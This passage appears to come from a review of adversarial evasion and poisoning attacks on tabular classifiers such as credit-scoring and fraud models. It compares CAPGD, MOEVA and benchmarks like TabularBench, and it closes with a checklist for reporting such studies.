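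The models start from different baselines. Niewzwaag and colleagues' transformer had an AUC of 0.905, on a dataset whose invented addresses may reveal the outcomes. Simonetto and colleagues warn that most prepared versions of the Lending Club data reveal the outcome, which makes prediction trivial. They removed every column that a lender would not have when the borrower applies, and an earlier version of their transformer had an AUC of 0.717.

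The attacks also differ in which features they can change and by how much. Niewzwaag and colleagues' PGD attack appears to change only four features. Simonetto and colleagues fix the 19 features that the lender controls and allow changes to the rest. If the PGD attack does change only four features, its limit of 0.1 on each allows a Euclidean distance of at most 0.2, while Simonetto and colleagues allow 0.5. These distances are comparable only if both groups scale their features in the same way.

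Class balance affects some measures but not others, so a researcher who balances the data before testing can make the same attack look much worse or much milder, depending on the measure. In the earlier invented example, with 50 frauds among 10,000 payments, the attack cut precision from 29% to 9% but hardly changed accuracy. With 5,000 frauds and 5,000 genuine payments, and the same recall and false-alarm rates, precision would fall only from 99% to 95%, but accuracy from 89.5% to 59.5%.

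A lower threshold makes a model harder to evade, but it also leads the model to refuse more honest people. If models flag different shares of cases, one may seem more robust only because it flags more. Carminati and colleagues' bank replay avoids this by having every model flag the same share.

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, tested ten combinations of attacker access to the model, the training data and the rules that valid rows obey. Without a defence, the credit models were vulnerable to attacks prepared on a surrogate model, even when the attacker had only other loans from the same source and none of the lender's training rows. The surrogate attacks failed completely when the attacker did not know which features were immutable or how the features were related. Such failures come largely from the validity checks,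 since an invalid row counts as a failed attack whatever the model predicts.

### The Constrained Adaptive Attack on credit data

The attack that Simonetto and colleagues propose in both papers tries a fast method first and uses a slow search only on the rows where the fast method fails.

In the 2024 version, the fast method is CAPGD, a form of projected gradient descent that takes account of feasibility rules. It looks for a row x that maximises

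model's loss at x − sum of the penalties for broken rules

If a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts, the penalty is max(0, open − total), so a row with 12 open accounts and 10 in total has a penalty of 2. After each step, CAPGD recalculates any feature that a formula determines from the others. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows, and each step keeps part of the direction of the previous one. It runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.

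The slow method is the genetic search MOEVA, which produces 100 new altered rows in each of 100 generations. It keeps the rows that do best on three aims: a wrong prediction, a small change and few broken rules. MOEVA uses the model's scores but no gradients, and it queries the model about 10,000 times per loan application.

The combined attack succeeds if either method produces a valid row within the budget that the model misclassifies. Simonetto and colleagues tested it on five neural networks for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet are based on transformers. RLN learns a separate penalty for each weight, STG learns which features to ignore, and VIME is first trained to fill in missing values. The table shows the percentage of defaulters that each model rejects at a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

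| Model | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | Combined | After adversarial training: no attack | After adversarial training: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

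These figures are recall, because they cover only defaulters, although Simonetto and colleagues call them accuracy. Among the defaulters each model had caught, the combined attack's success rate was 89% for TabTransformer, 100% for RLN and 19% for STG.

The five models had nearly the same recall before the attack, so a lender choosing between them on ordinary performance would not have seen these differences.

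Adversarial training lowered the success rate to 5% for TabTransformer and 9% for RLN. This is better evidence for the defence than Niewzwaag and colleagues' grid of training and test attacks, because the attack here runs afresh on the finished model. In the 2023 version, raising the search from 10,000 to 40,000 queries per row did not make the attack more successful against either defended model. For the other architectures, the defence either had little effect or made the model unusable, as with the adversarially trained TabNet, which approves every defaulter.

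The table does not include good borrowers, so a model that refused everybody would score 100 in every column. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of about 0.72 that catches 70% of defaulters also refuses roughly 38% of good borrowers. TabTransformer's recall rose after adversarial training, which may mean that it refuses more good borrowers as well as more defaulters.

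### Curves of damage against budget

Researchers measure how recall falls as the attack budget grows by attacking the same rows at several budgets and plotting the remaining recall. For logistic regression, they can calculate this curve without running an attack, because the model's formula gives each refused defaulter's distance to the threshold. If four refused defaulters are at distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, two can cross the threshold with a budget of 0.35 and three with a budget of 0.5.

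Simonetto and colleagues ran the combined attack on the undefended credit models at four budgets. The table again gives the percentage of defaulters refused.

| Budget | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 69.5 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| 0.25 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 59.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 53.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 38.5 | 0.4 |
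| 5 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 48.9 | 0.3 |

Almost every attack on RLN and TabNet succeeds even at the smallest budget, so the two models can't be compared at the budgets tested. Their attack success rates may differ at a smaller budget of 0.05, which could be closer to what an applicant can change.

Which model performs better can also depend on the attack budget. On the hospital records in the same study, TabTransformer caught more critical cases than VIME without an attack (75.5% against 72.3%) but fewer at a budget of 0.5 (45.9% against 50.3%).

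In the last row of the table, STG's recall under attack rises from 38.5% to 48.9% as the budget grows from 1 to 5. This rise cannot be a property of the model, because any altered row allowed at a budget of 1 is also allowed at 5, so the best attack cannot do worse with the larger budget. At 5, the attack must have missed altered rows that it had found at 1, perhaps because the larger space is harder to search. Changing a category moves one column of a one-hot code from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.41, so if the budget counts those columns, such changes become possible only at 5.

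### A hard model or a poor search

The same experiments show how a short search can make a weak model look robust. On network traffic records, CAPGD did no damage to any of the five models. MOEVA with 100 generations then reduced TabNet's recall to zero but left RLN's at 94.0%. RLN's recall fell to 24.1% with 200 generations and to zero with 1,000. Raising the distance budget from 0.5 to 5 had made no difference, so the length of the search had been the limit. TabTransformer and STG still caught about 95% of the malicious traffic after 1,000 generations. They may be robust, or attacking them may require a different search.

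Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength between papers. Simonetto and colleagues reported in 2023 that CPGD, the predecessor of CAPGD, reduced RLN's recall on the credit data from 68.1% to 1.9%. In the 2024 paper, CPGD left recall at its starting value of 68.3% with the same budget. One possible reason is a difference in the published formulas. In both papers, the first step is a tenth of the budget and each later step is ten times smaller. But only the 2023 formula rescales every gradient to a length of 1, so the 2024 version would hardly change a row when the model's gradients are small.

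Longer searches can appear to do worse. In the 2023 experiments, raising MOEVA's effort from 10,000 to 40,000 queries increased RLN's recall on the credit data from 0.6% to 7.6%. A search that kept the best row it had seen would not do worse with more queries, apart from random variation between runs. Perhaps MOEVA returns rows from its final generation, by which point the search may have replaced a successful evasion with a row that has a smaller change.

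Exact calculation avoids this problem where it is possible. For neural networks, a researcher can lengthen the search until the damage stops growing, try several starting points, and count a row as evaded if any attack succeeds on it. Simonetto and colleagues' results support counting success by any attack, because a graph search based on Kireev and colleagues' work reduced STG's recall on the credit data to 53.0%, slightly below the combined attack's 53.6%.

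### What the benchmarks cover

A benchmark fixes the data, the budget and the attack so that researchers can compare models directly. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses the combined attack on the same five architectures, with datasets on credit, phishing, botnets, malware and hospital patients. It covers more than 200 models, with and without adversarial training and added artificial rows. Its credit results without added rows are identical to those above, so they are not independent confirmation.

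No method of adding rows was best everywhere. The simplest, Cutmix, builds a new row by mixing half the features of two rows from the same class. It gave the best results in seven of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture. On the credit data, the correlation between performance with and without an attack rose from 0.15 with standard training to 0.76 with adversarial training. The higher correlation doesn't show that a lender can judge robustness from ordinary recall, because recall under attack can't exceed recall without one, and a model that refuses more applicants will tend to score higher on both.

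TabularBench also compares attacks that obey the feasibility rules with attacks that ignore them. Among models with standard training, robustness to one kind of attack was unrelated to robustness to the other. Attacks that ignore the rules make models look safer in TabularBench, which counts invalid rows as failed attacks, but less safe in a study that never checks validity, because impossible rows then count as successful attacks.

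*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares five full-knowledge attacks on four models and eleven datasets. Besides success, it measures how far each attack moves a row, how many features it changes, how unusual the altered row is for the data, and how much the attack alters features that normally vary little. These measures help distinguish attacks that succeed with small changes from those that succeed by making large ones. However, the benchmark counts any wrong prediction as a success, including the refusal of a borrower who would have repaid. A lender would need to count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately.

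TabularBench contains no logistic regression, decision tree, random forest or boosted trees. Simonetto et al. say that their neural networks perform about as well as XGBoost on these tasks, but they did not attack XGBoost. They could have used MOEVA, which needs only the model's scores and works on trees. The attacks in He et al. follow gradients, which trees lack. The standard benchmarks therefore largely omit the tree-based models that many firms use.

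### Which model families are easier to evade

Outside the benchmarks, the evidence on evasion is mixed. Exact calculations showed that boosted trees and random forests were easy to evade on Kantchelian and colleagues' digit data but very robust on Zaro's network traffic data, where the attacker could change only about half of the features. On online payment data, robust training alone made Gerlach and colleagues' ensembles much harder to evade. The training method and the features an attacker can change therefore seem to matter at least as much as the model family.

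The bank replay by Carminati and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison of logistic regression with other model families, because every detector flagged 1% of transfers. Logistic regression lost more of its advantage over random flagging than the random forest did, even though its recall fell by fewer percentage points. The forest's recall fell by 58 points, from 96% on ordinary frauds to 38% on the attacks, and logistic regression's fell by 44 points, from 46% to 2%. Flagging 1% of transfers at random catches 1% of frauds, so the forest lost 61% of its advantage over that baseline and logistic regression lost 98%. XGBoost and the neural network each lost 87%.

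This ranking did not hold in a different setting. In Biarese's experiments on the same bank's data, thieves stole far less when the detector was a logistic regression than when it was a random forest.

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest under both evasion and poisoning, though on images and news articles. PGD with a budget of 0.05 per pixel cut logistic regression's accuracy on handwritten digits to 32%. The random forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on small colour photographs at a budget of 0.01. But the researchers attacked the forest only with perturbations computed against a logistic regression, so its result mainly shows that those perturbations transferred badly. An exact solver or a score-based search might have reduced the forest's accuracy much more.

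At a budget of 0.02, the support vector machine's accuracy on digits was 55.6% under PGD and 54.3% under the simpler FGSM. The study attributes the difference to PGD's smaller steps stalling once a row has crossed the boundary. The gap is about the size of the reported uncertainty, but if it is real, the higher accuracy under PGD reflects a weakness in the attack rather than extra robustness in the model.

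The same study found that linear models were easier to copy through queries, and the copies agreed with the original models on up to 96% of predictions. An attacker can use such a copy to calculate an evasion, so logistic regression's simplicity helps outside attackers as well as lenders who want to measure the risk.

There is little evidence on single trees. Kazoom and colleagues' attack succeeded about equally often against a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and logistic regression, but success rates near 96% are too high to show differences between the models. A useful experiment would train all four on one loan dataset, set their thresholds to refuse the same share of good borrowers, and calculate exact distances over the same mutable features. Methods for this exist, but the ensembles would need to be small enough for a solver to handle.

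### Which model families are easier to poison

Random label errors generally harm linear models more than forests. In *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models*, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the random forest's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on both image datasets. On news articles, it lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 8.0 points and the support vector machine's by 7.6. A credit scorecard would probably lose less accuracy because it has far fewer weights and many more training rows.

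The forest's advantage disappears when the attacker chooses which rows to mislabel. The same study used a surrogate model to find the articles that were easiest to classify and mislabeled 10% of the training set by choosing from these, which lowered the forest's score by 13.7 points. This agrees with Alparslan's experiments on tabular data, where a single false copy of the target row reversed nearly all of a random forest's correct predictions but hardly any of logistic regression's.

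A model's settings can reverse such rankings. The forest in *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* limits each tree to ten levels, while Alparslan's has no depth limit. Kühlem and colleagues' boosted trees resisted a backdoor much better when each leaf had to hold many rows, but those experiments did not include logistic regression.

Reddy and colleagues' poisoning results do not show whether logistic regression or a decision tree is more vulnerable, because replacing the whole training file reduced both to near-chance performance. A fair comparison would let the attacker alter the same number of training rows for each model family, and would report the overall drop in performance separately from the attack's success rate on chosen cases.

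### A reporting checklist

A study of attacks on a tabular classifier should report:

- The score before and after the attack, its chance level, and recall and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.
- The class balance in training and testing, and the number of rows attacked.
- The mutable features, the rules that altered rows must obey, and the scaling method.
- The budget in original units, such as dollars of stated income, with results at several budgets.
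- What the attacker knows, and how many queries each attempt takes.
- The wrong answer the attacker wants, and the denominator of the success rate.
- For poisoning, the number of rows altered and the damage from the same number of random changes.
- For a defence, results from a new attack on the finished model.
- An exact result where one is possible, or evidence that a longer search does no more damage.
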